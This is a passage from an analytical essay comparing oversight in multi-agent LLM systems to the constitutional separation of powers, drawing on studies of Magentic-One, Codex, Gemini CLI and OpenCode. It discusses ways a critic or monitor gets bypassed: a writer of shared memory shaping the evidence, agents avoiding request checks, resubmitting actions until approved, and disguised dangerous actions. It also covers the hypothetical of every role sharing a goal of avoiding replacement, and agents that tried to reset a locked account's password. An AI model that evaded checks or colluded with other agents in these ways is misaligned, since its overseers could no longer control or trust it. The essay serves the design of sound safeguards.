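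Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted in writing that the orchestrator would have low calibration error, because it adjusts the specialists' answers before giving a final probability. Its calibration error was the second highest of the five, slightly below that of consensus in their table, although their text describes it as the highest. Its resolution was narrowly the highest. Neither figure is precise, because there were about ten events in each probability band.

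In the consensus arrangement, work ended when the agents agreed, which is easier than reaching an accurate forecast. When asked whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive an Oscar nomination, which she did, the agents started with different views and converged on a probability of 35 per cent. The other four arrangements gave probabilities between 83 and 87 per cent, close to the market price.

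These results are evidence against using a model as orchestrator when the job is to combine several opinions about one number. They are weaker evidence about work like Magentic-One's, where the agents have different tools and one agent's result determines what another should do next. With web search off, the specialists had little to specialise in, and all of them could see the market price. The arrangements also used very different amounts of computation, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov deliberately did not control.

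### Control of the shared memory

An orchestrator can influence a judge's verdict by controlling what the judge reads. Many systems keep a shared memory, a store of notes and results that several roles can read and write. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, tested the effect of sharing this memory. One design used a single agent. Another separated the planner from the executor but had them share a memory. The last put the planner, executor and memory on separate servers, and roles consulted the memory only on demand.

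Sompalle tested three designs at six noise levels, with between 6 and 25 distractors. Each of the 18 configurations ran GPT-4o on 15 tasks from MCPBench, a benchmark of tool use. All three designs completed every task. With little noise, the single agent scored higher than the fully separated design on all five measures of quality, by between 0.12 and 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 10. Sompalle reports no margins of error, and the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

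| Running time | 6 distractors | 25 distractors | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71 s | 231 s | 3.2 times |
| Split roles, shared memory | 108 s | 244 s | 2.3 times |
| Split roles, separate memory | 189 s | 260 s | 1.4 times |

Sompalle concludes that separated roles work better under heavy noise because their running time grows more slowly. But the single agent was still the fastest with 25 distractors, so the separated design would become faster only if the trend continued beyond the range tested. The design with split roles and a shared memory did not score best on any quality measure, and Sompalle calls it an "anti-pattern".

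Shared memory affects authority as well as efficiency, because whoever writes the notes can control what information reaches the other agents. Suppose an executor searches a customer database, finds 40 complaints and writes "no serious complaints" in the shared notes. A critic that can read only the notes will probably approve a report that repeats this. The executor has then determined the critic's verdict, even if the harness enforces that verdict perfectly. An orchestrator that writes a summary for the critic gains the same power.

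How much power a role gets this way depends on its permissions. If a role can only add entries under its own name, it can still mislead, but a later reader can compare its entries with those of other roles. A role that can change or delete entries can remove the evidence against itself. In Fourney and colleagues' logs, some agents overwrote each other's progress because it was unclear who was responsible for what.

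Magentic-One's Orchestrator can delete information indirectly. Each new plan clears the workers' contexts, and what they then learn about the failed attempt depends largely on what the Orchestrator puts in the task ledger and its instructions. Clearing the contexts may well help a team that is stuck, but if WebSurfer found a fact that contradicted the plan and the Orchestrator left it out, the other workers have no way to recover it. The workers also influence the Orchestrator through what they report. In one logged failure, WebSurfer and FileSurfer did not pass on their findings, and the Orchestrator had to decide without that information.

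Letting the critic choose what to read from an unalterable log like Anthropic's would be a better safeguard than putting the memory on its own server, as Sompalle did. A separate server does not determine who may write to the memory.

### A cabinet that nobody inside can dismiss

Madison thought the separation of powers failed when the same people held all the power of two departments. In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator alone writes the plan and decides whether the result satisfies the request. Execution is only partly separate. Fourney and colleagues compare the Orchestrator to someone giving technical support by telephone, who knows what to do but cannot touch the computer. WebSurfer chooses which button to click, but workers act only when the Orchestrator calls them. The Orchestrator can also often manage without a particular worker. When Fourney and colleagues removed Coder and ComputerTerminal,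 FileSurfer solved one task by reading a program and predicting its output.

This system has five agents, but one of them plans, assigns the work and makes the final judgment. Adding a "critic" agent would not change that, because the manager in Microsoft's current version would decide whether to call the critic and whether to take its advice.

A defender of the design could reply that fused powers have served some countries well. Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, argued in *The English Constitution* (1867) that the strength of British government lay in the "nearly complete fusion" of its executive and legislative powers. The cabinet, a committee drawn from the legislature to run the executive, joined the two. Bagehot preferred this to the American system, in which a president and a hostile Congress could obstruct each other until the next election. An orchestrator has the same advantage,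 because the agent that directs the work can change a failed plan at once without another agent's agreement.

Bagehot's cabinet, however, depended on parliament, which could dismiss it. He thought much of the system's value came from this, because a parliament that can bring down a government has a reason to watch it closely. No worker in Magentic-One can dismiss the Orchestrator. The stall counter is a little like a vote of no confidence, but the Orchestrator alone judges whether work has stalled, and when the counter reaches its limit, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and stays in charge. It also has something like a cabinet's power to dissolve parliament, but without an election, because the new plan wipes the workers' memories.

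The Orchestrator also combines more powers than the government Bagehot described, which joined the legislature and the executive but left ordinary trials to judges, because it also decides when the work is done.

The people who can remove an orchestrator are outside the loop. A developer can replace Microsoft's standard manager with their own, and a user who has switched on plan review can send a plan back. The orchestrator is therefore more like a minister whom a king can dismiss at will than a cabinet answerable to parliament. Outside limits also matter in practice. During development, Magentic-One's agents failed to log in to a test website so many times that the site suspended the account, and the agents then tried to reset the account's password. Fourney and colleagues report that missing tools, missing accounts or human observers stopped attempts of this kind, but they mention no case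 in which another agent did.

A harness could let the system replace its own orchestrator. For instance, code could pass the ledger to a different model after two failed plans, or when a critic rejects the work. In the second case, the critic would need a way to reach the harness without going through the orchestrator.

### Fixed code as a rule of procedure

All of this assumes that the orchestrator has discretion, and simple code has almost none. A harness may always call the planner, then the executor, then the critic, and finish only when the critic approves. Such a harness is more like a parliament's standing orders, which require a bill to go through its stages in sequence, than a fourth power ruling the other three. It runs the review however confident the executor's report is. VeriMAP's coordinator, which enforces the planner's tests, works much like this.

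This reply seems right where the orchestrator's job is to assign work and enforce verdicts, and it is a good reason to keep those two powers in code. Code can count rounds or check for an approval, but it usually cannot judge whether a research report answers the question, so a model or a person has to do that. The code can still make sure that the judge is not the agent that planned the work, and that the planner cannot choose which evidence the judge sees.

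A fixed sequence is less flexible than Magentic-One, which can send a task to a different worker as soon as a web page turns out to be useless. A rule can also do harm even when it leaves no room for discretion. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's pipeline always ended with a forecaster that had to give a number. On a bet about an American football game, the other four arrangements had no basis for a forecast and answered 50 per cent, while the pipeline answered 25 per cent and was wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute this to the earlier stages having produced some analysis, however empty, which the last stage built on.

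A rule can also apply equally to every run and still favour one role. For example, buddyMe's rule resolves every deadlock in the generator's favour.

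## Measuring the authority each role holds

In a small system such as buddyMe, anyone who reads the harness's rules can see who wins a deadlock. Authority is harder to judge from the rules of a coding agent on a developer's computer, because the agent can often reach the same result by several routes, and a rule that blocks one may leave the others open. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring authority in such systems by listing results that a system might bring about and working out who could bring about each one, regardless of the names of roles and modes.

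The idea comes from separation of duty, an older rule in computer security that a sensitive task needs more than one person. For example, a bank may require one clerk to request a payment and another to approve it. The rule concerns only how many people must act together, so it is narrower than the separation of powers and easier to measure.

### From outcomes to scores

The method starts with a fixed list of outcomes, which are finished results such as the deletion of a particular file. Requesting or approving the deletion only contributes to the outcome. A participant is a person or language-model agent whose contribution can be told apart from everyone else's. Rules written in ordinary code can limit what participants do, but they don't count as participants.

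For each outcome, Chen and colleagues look for groups of participants that could bring it about under the system's actual permissions. A group is a minimal sufficient coalition if it can bring about the outcome but could not do so if any member were removed. Suppose an executor can delete a file only after the user approves. The executor and the user form a minimal sufficient coalition. If a planner joins them, the group is no longer minimal, because the executor and the user can delete the file without the planner.

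Three numbers follow from these coalitions:

- *v* is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can realise at all, however many participants it takes.
- *m* is the average number of participants that an outcome requires. For each outcome that the system can realise, the number is the size of its smallest coalition.
- *a*(*p*) is the score of a participant *p*. For each outcome *x*, let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes *p*. The score is the average of 1/*d* over all *n* outcomes, and an outcome adds 0 if *p* belongs to no such coalition:

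*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, and 1/3 if it needs two.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

A company might use a planner, an executor and a critic to run its website. The three outcomes on the list are editing a page, sending a newsletter and deleting a customer's account. The agents could keep the same prompts under each of the harnesses below.

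| What the harness permits | *m* | Planner | Executor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents hold the tools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the executor holds the tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the executor holds the tools, and the critic must approve deletions | 4/3 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| The same, and the planner must approve every action | 7/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

When the critic must approve deletions, two outcomes need one participant and the third needs two, so *m* is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 4/3. The executor scores (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 5/6, and the critic scores ½ divided by 3, or 1/6. If the planner must also approve everything, the three outcomes need two, two and three participants, so *m* is 7/3. The planner and the executor each score (½ + ½ + ⅓)/3, or 4/9, and the critic scores ⅓ divided by 3, or 1/9.

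Taking the tools away from the planner and the critic is useful because it confines them to their own jobs. But *m* stays at 1, and only an enforced approval raises it, because the executor can still do everything alone.

The critic's score falls from 1/6 to 1/9 when the planner gains a veto, although the critic can block deletions exactly as before. The planner and the executor end with equal scores, although the planner only approves and the executor acts. The scores therefore do not reflect Montesquieu's distinction between resolving and rejecting. They also do not reflect differences in function, since two executors that had to act together would produce the same *m* as an executor and a critic.

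A participant can also score high for an outcome that others could bring about without it. Suppose the executor can delete an account on its own, while a trainee executor needs the critic's approval. The minimal sufficient coalitions are the executor alone and the trainee with the critic. The smallest has one member, so *m* is 1, and the scores are 1 for the executor and 1/2 each for the trainee and the critic. The Shapley value, which Jiang and colleagues used to divide credit between planners and executors, would give the executor 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. It divides a fixed total, so an agent's share can rise only if another's falls.

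Chen and colleagues did not divide a fixed total among participants, because an executor that can delete an account can still do so when another agent gains the same power. Their score therefore measures what a participant could do, while *m* better indicates whether anyone could stop it.

### Three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and OpenCode. They compared 13 configurations over 599 outcomes, ranging from reading a private file to deploying software and changing who has access to a server. Each outcome has a definition of what counts as done. A deployment, for example, counts only if the running application changes, not just the stored code.

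They read the source code of specific versions of each product to find the possible routes, then tested routes in simulated environments with made-up data. When a route needed approval, they gave it themselves. The results therefore show what a group could do if its members agreed, but don't measure how often a reviewer would agree.

The table shows most of the configurations. The middle columns divide the realisable outcomes by the number of participants they require.

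| Configuration | Outcomes realised | One participant | Two | Three | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
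| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

In Codex's Ask mode the user reviews risky requests, and in Auto mode a separate model called the Guardian reviews them. Full Access removes the reviewer. It adds only two possible outcomes, a password change and the activation of a user group in a session that is already open. The larger change is that the main agent can realise all of the outcomes without anyone else's agreement, compared with 53 per cent in the other two modes.

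Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode's two modes, Plan and Build, realise the same 537 outcomes, each with one participant, although the modes look like a planner and an executor. *Agents*, in OpenCode's documentation, describes Build as the default coding agent and says that Plan "explores and plans without editing normal project files". Plan loses the file-editing tool but keeps the shell, which runs typed commands and can change a file just as well. Plan can also start a child agent that has Build's editing tool. No outcome on the list requires the user, whose score is zero.

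Plan does not necessarily behave like Build. Its instructions may keep it from editing files nearly all the time, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how often they do. The finding is that the split between the two modes depends on influence, because nothing in the permissions stops Plan from doing Build's work. OpenCode acknowledges on another documentation page that in Plan "shell commands are not generally denied".

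A developer can stop an agent from changing files by denying it shell access as well as editing. The main example in OpenCode's documentation, a read-only code reviewer, denies both. A shorter version further down the page denies only editing, so a developer who copied it would get a reviewer that could still change files through the shell, unless another setting denied shell access.

Gemini's Plan mode does withhold the shell, and the number of realisable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Most of those 76 are reads. Two products thus use the same name for very different amounts of authority, and a diagram with a box marked "planner" would not show the difference.

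Gemini's other modes differ in how often the user has to confirm an action. Default requires confirmation for 473 outcomes, a mode called Auto-edit for 382, and Yolo for only seven. All three realise the same 552 outcomes. A developer can also switch on model review, which adds a reviewing model called Conseca to nearly every route. In Default mode this raises *m* from 1.857 to 2.837 without removing any outcomes. The products come closest to separating authority with model review on, because more participants have to agree to the same outcomes.

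### Why some approval rules change nothing

A restriction lowers *v* only if it blocks every route to some outcome. It raises the number of participants an outcome requires only if it blocks, or adds a participant to, every route that any of the smallest coalitions could use. OpenCode's Plan blocks one of several routes, so it changes neither number.

A harness can check requests before approving them, for instance by asking the user about a command that looks dangerous. It can also run commands in a sandbox, which limits what any command can reach, whatever the request looks like. Chen and colleagues found that an agent could avoid some of the request checks in Codex and OpenCode. They reported this privately to both projects on 25 September 2026 and do not claim that either has confirmed it.

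The sandbox determined how much an agent gained by avoiding a check. Chen and colleagues examined eight file deletions, five inside the project folder and three outside it. In Codex's Ask and Auto modes, the agent could carry out the five inside the folder without a reviewer, but it needed approval for the other three because the sandbox kept it from reaching those files. OpenCode did not sandbox its shell commands, so its agent could carry out all eight deletions alone.

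A developer watching the screen in either product might see requests for approval and conclude that a gate protected the files. That conclusion is at most half right for seven of the 16 combinations of product and deletion.

### More agents, more holders of the same power

All three products let the main agent start others. Whether this is a step towards separation depends largely on whether the new agent can do alone what another could already do alone, or whether an outcome needs both agents. Chen and colleagues call the first case replication of authority and the second separation of authority.

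Most of the added agents examined replicate authority. An agent that Codex starts has the same permissions as its parent, so it scores 0.764 in Ask and Auto and 1 in Full Access, the same as the main agent. If Codex started ten agents, each could delete a project file on its own, and none could stop another.

An agent's documented role is a poor guide to its authority. OpenCode's documentation describes an agent called Explore that searches and reads code "without editing files". But Explore keeps shell access and scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. The documentation also says that a child agent "uses its own configured permissions", so a restriction on the parent does not automatically apply to the child. In Gemini's Default mode, the Generalist agent matches the main agent's 0.527, the Investigator scores 0.115 because it can only read, and the CLI Help agent scores zero.

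Separating roles lowers the authority score of the agent being checked. In Gemini's Yolo mode, the main agent scores 0.916. With model review on, it scores 0.468 and the reviewer scores 0.450, because nearly every outcome then requires both.

Codex's Guardian does some of each. It reviews 279 outcomes, which is the user's job in Ask mode, and the user scores 0.233 for it. The Guardian scores 0.457, because it can also carry out 134 outcomes alone:

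(134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457

Of these, 104 only read information, but others change something, for example by undoing pending changes in a database. The Guardian's profile is read-only, but that setting covers only files, and a program can change many other things. The main agent could already realise those 134 outcomes alone, so the Guardian's extra powers leave *m* unchanged. But they let a critic act without review, which few developers would expect from a component they added as a check.

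### Job titles, tools and procedures

A role's name therefore reveals little about its authority, though it might still improve the agent's work. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested whether it does by asking GPT-4o mini to write programs that learn to make predictions from a dataset. Some versions of the prompt gave the model a job title (data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer). Others gave it a tool that summarises the dataset's columns, or step-by-step instructions based on expert practice.

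The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many of a program's positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The maximum is 100. (On a fifth dataset, where the task was to predict a number, most versions did about equally well.)

| | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No title, tool or instructions | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A job title only | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
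| The tool, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Expert instructions, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |

Job titles alone made almost no difference. The tool helped on the WiFi data, where the model seems to have lacked information about the columns, but hurt performance on EU-IT. The expert instructions helped most, especially on Yelp and Volkert. Some Yelp scores with instructions reached 100, which is suspiciously high for predicting star ratings and may mean that a column revealed the answer.

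Orogat and colleagues report the tool's effect on WiFi as 78.6, but that version also had the title "researcher". Without a title, the score with the tool was 62.0. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini is also an old and fairly weak model, and a stronger one might need neither the tool nor the instructions.

This is evidence about dividing work rather than authority, because no agent in the experiment could block another and the scores measure only the quality of the resulting programs. The result still counts against the common practice of creating roles by giving one model three prompts with different job titles and the same tools. Such a split may improve neither the work nor the distribution of authority.

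Orogat and colleagues also noticed that an agent may have access to a tool and never use it. GPT-4o mini did not call a tool when the prompt presented it as optional, but did when the prompt named it as the way to look up prices. Claude Opus 5 used the tool under both prompts. AuthorityLens would give the agent the same score in every case, because the score reflects what the permissions allow.

### What the numbers leave out

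Every outcome on the list has equal weight, so setting the tab stops in a terminal counts as much as deleting a directory. Suppose a developer required approval for only the ten most destructive of the 599 outcomes and let the agent do everything else alone. That might be a sensible design, but *m* would be 1 + 10/599, or about 1.017, barely different from its value with no approval. Chen and colleagues note that other weights are possible, but someone would have to choose them.

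The figures also apply only to the versions the researchers obtained in August 2026, and an update could change them. The researchers may also have missed routes. A missed route could make another outcome possible or reduce the number of participants an outcome needs, so the products may have more authority, and fewer effective checks, than the table suggests.

The score does not measure influence. The method usually treats assigning a task as preparation, so a planner that writes every instruction but approves nothing scores zero. Magentic-One's Orchestrator would probably score low for actions that its workers carry out, although they act only when it calls them. The score also does not reflect how much an executor decides for itself when it chooses how to carry out a step.

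Finally, a reviewer counts fully no matter how carelessly it reviews. The critic with a veto in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' experiment would count as a second participant, although it did almost nothing to prevent illegal moves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that people also approve most of agents' requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving.

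Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, among ordinary prompts, and 143 of them (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic makes the automatic check and had a commercial reason to show that it works. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. However, these factors don't easily explain such a large gap.

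Human reviewers rejected only six commands that the automatic check had allowed. If a harness had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. Adding the person would have raised the number of required participants by one, just as adding the automatic check would, but increased protection by less than one percentage point.

Users may also give up their veto. Chen and colleagues assumed in their OpenCode and Gemini tests that the user had no saved approvals. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point either switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. If users of the other products do the same, fewer outcomes need their consent than the table shows.

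Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those plans are probably rejected over taste or misunderstandings rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people check one plan more actively than dozens of commands. However, an approved plan binds the executor only if the harness enforces it.

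## Whether agents in different roles are independent enough to check each other

A harness can require a critic's approval, but it cannot guarantee that the critic will ever object. Constitutional writers faced the same problem, since Congress's power to resist the president achieves nothing if its members never use it. The classic answer is in *The Federalist 51*, probably written by Madison.

### Madison's premises

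Madison thought that written boundaries between departments would not hold by themselves. He wanted to arrange the government so that each department kept the others in their places, and he set out what this would take:

- **Appointment.** Each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others.
- **Pay.** Office-holders should depend as little as possible on another department for their salaries. Otherwise, Madison says, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".
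- **Means.** They need legal powers to resist encroachment by the others.
- **Motive.** They need a personal reason to use those powers. Madison finds it by connecting "the interest of the man" with the rights of his office, so that a senator who defends the Senate's powers also defends his own.

If these conditions hold, office-holders will restrain each other even when none of them is especially virtuous. Madison also saw this method at work in all the lesser offices of government, where each official's private interest could protect the public's rights. Even a system as modest as an agent pipeline can therefore be tested against it.

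Agents fall furthest short of government branches in their motive to defend their own powers. A critic may well object often, because a prompt can tell it to be sceptical and a developer can train a model to find faults. But it has no stake in whether the harness keeps calling it or expands its powers. A senator has a reason to protect the Senate's powers because he expects to use them himself next year.

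A sceptical prompt seems to be an easier way than ambition to make a critic agent object, as long as the developer wants it to. Madison relied on officeholders' ambition because nobody else could remove it, but a developer who finds a critic tiresome can soften its prompt in a minute.

Agents can do better on means, because the harness can enforce a veto. But Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be enough to protect the executive, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Rajasekaran's early evaluator had the first problem, since it found real faults and then approved the work. Madison's remedy for an overly strong legislature was to divide it into two houses, chosen in different ways and working on different principles. The executor is the strongest role in most agent systems, so the equivalent would be to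 split its tools between two executors that must act together, though developers more often add a critic.

One developer can choose every agent without making the agents depend on each other for their appointment. Madison's ideal also had a single source of appointments, since he would have liked the people to choose the members of all three branches so that no branch depended on another. A fixed pipeline meets this standard if the planner and the executor have no say in which critic the harness calls or what its prompt contains. A system like Magentic-One does not, because the Orchestrator decides which workers act and what instructions they get. The closest equivalent to an officeholder's pay is probably an agent's supply of calls, context and computing resources. An orchestrator that controls this supply can deprive a role of what it needs without abolishing it.

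The developer still differs from Madison's people in two ways. The people were to choose each branch through channels that had no communication with one another, while one developer may write every prompt and put the same misunderstanding into all of them. The people also have to wait for an election, while a developer can re-prompt or delete an agent halfway through a job. This control is an advantage if the aim is to protect the developer from the agents' mistakes, and Madison likewise considered dependence on the people the primary control on government. But a customer whose account the agents might close may need protection from the developer, and no agent is independent of the developer.

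Agents that belong to different organisations come much closer to Madison's conditions. Suppose a shopper's agent requests a payment and the bank's agent checks it for fraud. Neither side can rewrite the other's prompt, and the shopper and the bank lose money from different mistakes. The rival interests belong to the people and companies the agents act for, so the models don't need ambitions of their own. The check could still fail if both agents ran on the same model and missed the same fraud.

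### When one party holds every branch

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politics does not fit Madison's premise that officeholders will defend their own institution, because politicians usually care more about their party. Congress has a reason to resist the president when different parties hold the two branches, but much of that reason disappears when one party holds both, even though the constitution has not changed.

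The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) accepts that parties often provide the check, but sees this as a breakdown of Madison's system. It argues that members of Congress should defend Congress's powers whoever is president, and calls those who do so only against the other party's president "situational constitutionalists".

New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports the party thesis with a list of occasions when Congress seriously checked the executive. Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place with a Republican in the White House and Democrats in control of at least part of Congress. The list offers some support, but it is a selection of famous cases and leaves out the televised 1966 hearings on the Vietnam War, when a committee under J. William Fulbright, a Democrat,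 challenged a Democratic president's policy.

Fulbright's hearings fit better with the legal scholar Elinson's argument that disagreement within parties is central to whether Congress resists a president. He finds that congressional majorities have yet to mount a sustained defence of Congress's powers against a president of the other party. *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* objects more generally that a branch has no single interest to defend, because it consists of people and smaller institutions with varying incentives.

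These replies matter for agents because they suggest that labels are an unreliable measure of independence. Two branches may disagree even when one party controls both, and they may fail to check each other even when different parties control them. Similarly, the number of different models in a system is only a rough guide to how independent its roles are. It matters more whether the critic objects when the executor is wrong.

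### One model in every role

A model shared by every role resembles a party in that it connects offices that the diagram shows as separate. Its effect depends on a probability that the critic's general accuracy does not reveal:

P(harm gets through) = P(executor proposes harm) × P(critic approves, given that the executor proposed it)

Suppose an executor proposes a harmful action in 10 of every 100 tasks, and its critic misses 10 per cent of harmful actions on a general test. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the executor's mistakes, one harmful action gets through per 100 tasks. If the critic misses 60 per cent of the harmful actions this executor proposes, six get through, even though the critic's accuracy on the general test is the same.

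*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the errors of over 350 models overlap. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options to a question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for the usual advice to use a different model as the critic, because the models good enough for the job may also make the most similar errors.

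Agreement on wrong exam answers is not quite the probability in the formula, and answering exam questions is a different task from reviewing actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests something closer to a critic's job. Jing told three models from different families to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 cases five times. Across the three models, disguised dangerous actions got through in 94.7 per cent of attempts.

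Jing does not report how often the models failed on the same case, but the pooled figure sets a minimum. The models stopped 5.3 per cent of these attempts on average. Assuming each model judged the same number of attempts, the three together could have stopped at most about 16 per cent, even if no two stopped the same one. At least 84 per cent would therefore have passed all three, so a panel of three reviewers, each with a veto, would have provided little protection.

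The overlap was smaller for openly dangerous actions. One model permitted all of them, but the pooled rate across the three models was 78.1 per cent, so the other two must have stopped about a third on average. A second model from another family would have helped here. However, all three models had the same prompt, so some of their shared failures may come from the prompt rather than from similarities between the models. A developer who writes one prompt for models from different companies still influences all of them.

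Jing also found that repeated runs of the same model on the same case agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model, even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. A second call to the executor's own model can therefore catch a random error, much as a party member sometimes votes against the leadership. But the same randomness makes it easier for an executor to get a bad action approved by resubmitting it. If a critic wrongly approves a given action one time in five, an executor that submits it five times has a 67 per cent chance of at least one approval.

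Party loyalty and a shared model undermine checks for different reasons. A loyal member of Congress may see an abuse and keep quiet because exposing it would hurt the party. A critic that uses the same model as the executor more often fails because it does not recognise the mistake. Anthropic's finding that agents overpraise their own work is closer to partisanship, but it concerns biased judgment rather than a decision to keep quiet.

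A rival who might win the seat can give a silent politician a reason to speak, but a critic with a blind spot needs a test result or another source of information. Making the critic more hostile to the executor may only produce more false alarms. Voters can also allow for party membership because it is public, whereas developers must test agents to discover the errors they share.

The comparison with the separation of powers would be much closer if training had given a model an unwanted goal, such as avoiding being replaced. Every role that ran on that model might then pursue the goal, and the critic could recognise what the executor was doing and approve it because it shared that goal. None of these measurements tests for this, and a critic's good record at catching honest mistakes would be little evidence against it.

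### Checks that need no rival

Many useful checks do not depend on motive. A smoke alarm has none, and a bookkeeper who compares the ledger with the bank statement can find an error without any ambition to replace the person who made it. These checks work because they rely on something other than the opinion of the person being checked.

Agent roles can have this kind of independence if the harness gives them different evidence, tools or tests. Rajasekaran's harness did this by letting the evaluator operate the finished program. A gate written in ordinary code can be more independent. Jing points out that such a gate works the same way whichever model proposed an action. It cannot share a model's blind spots, though whoever wrote its rules may have overlooked something.

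This is a strong reply to the claim that role splits are useless without rival interests. It also makes the number of agents less important, because the harness could run the same test on a single agent's output and get most of the benefit. A separate critic is worth having where the work requires deciding what to test or interpreting a result that code cannot interpret.

Waldron gives another reason for separation that doesn't depend on rivalry. His idea of articulated governance requires decisions to be made in distinct stages, and he considers what value those stages would have if one person held all the powers. His example is the Diplock courts of Northern Ireland, where judges often tried criminal cases without a jury during the Troubles. The judge had to do the jury's job as well as his own. He would formally direct himself on the law, make separate findings of fact and only then, if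 the verdict was guilty, pass sentence.

Waldron calls this separation "in thought". He considers it better than blurring the jobs together, but hardly enough for constitutional government. He illustrates the weakness with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's absolute ruler. Such a ruler may announce general laws before punishing anyone, but he can repeal any law that troubles him, so in Hobbes's view the laws never bind him.

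One model prompted to play all three roles is in much the same position as a Diplock judge, who sits without a jury and decides both law and fact, but a harness can keep the stages apart more strictly. Its code can enforce their order and control what the model sees in each call, whereas a judge who has read inadmissible evidence cannot forget it. For example, the harness can have the model write the acceptance tests before any output exists and then keep them fixed, so that the model cannot tailor the tests to excuse bad work it produces later.

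This matches Waldron's idea that each stage should do its own kind of work. He wants a legislature to debate general rules without a particular person in mind, because the debate suffers once legislators are thinking about how to deal with that person. VeriMAP's planner has a similar problem because it may rewrite its tests after a failure, although sometimes the test itself was wrong.

Waldron sees the stages as a way to channel the use of power rather than restrict it, so his argument does not support the claim that agents check each other. The delay between stages lets the person affected find out what is happening and respond. A harness provides that benefit only if it gives someone a chance to respond in time, for instance by showing a customer the reasons for closing an account before the executor closes it.

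### Better work and protection from abuse

Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then be obliged "to controul itself". Most role splits between agents serve the first task, because developers introduce them so that a system can do its job at all. Efficiency has also been a motive in constitutional design. Waldron quotes Vile's account of the philosopher John Locke, who separated law-making from execution partly because laws take little time to make but need constant enforcement, which a large assembly is too slow to provide. Locke also wanted to prevent abuse, because people who both make and execute the laws may exempt themselves from them.

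The purposes call for different standards of success. To improve output, a critic only has to raise average quality enough to justify its cost. Suppose a critic stops 95 of every 100 fraudulent refund requests that an executor would otherwise pay. If the requests arrive roughly at random, that is an excellent result. But someone who discovers what the five it misses have in common can send only requests like those, and the critic will stop almost none of them.

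Errors that the executor and critic share are much more serious when the roles are split to protect against abuse. In ordinary quality control, shared errors mean that the critic catches fewer mistakes than expected, but an attacker can exploit them to get past both agents. The relevant test would measure how many bad actions get through when someone is trying hard to find actions that both agents miss. Most studies of role splits report average scores, which don't measure this.

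The difference also determines when a developer may remove a critic. Rajasekaran wanted working software, so it was sensible to stop using his evaluator on tasks that a newer model could handle alone. A bank that requires a second signature on large payments keeps the rule even when the first clerk makes fewer mistakes, because the rule also guards against fraud.

A single safeguard, such as requiring a person's approval before a database deletion, can stop some honest mistakes and some attacks. But a developer who added it to prevent mistakes may remove it once mistakes become rare, without noticing that it also protects against attacks.

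### Separate functions inside one agency

Since most agent systems have one head, a single government agency may be a better comparison than a whole government. The United States Federal Trade Commission can accuse a company of an unfair practice and later decide whether the company did it. The court in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* explained that Congress required the agency to separate these jobs internally to reduce the unfairness of combining them.

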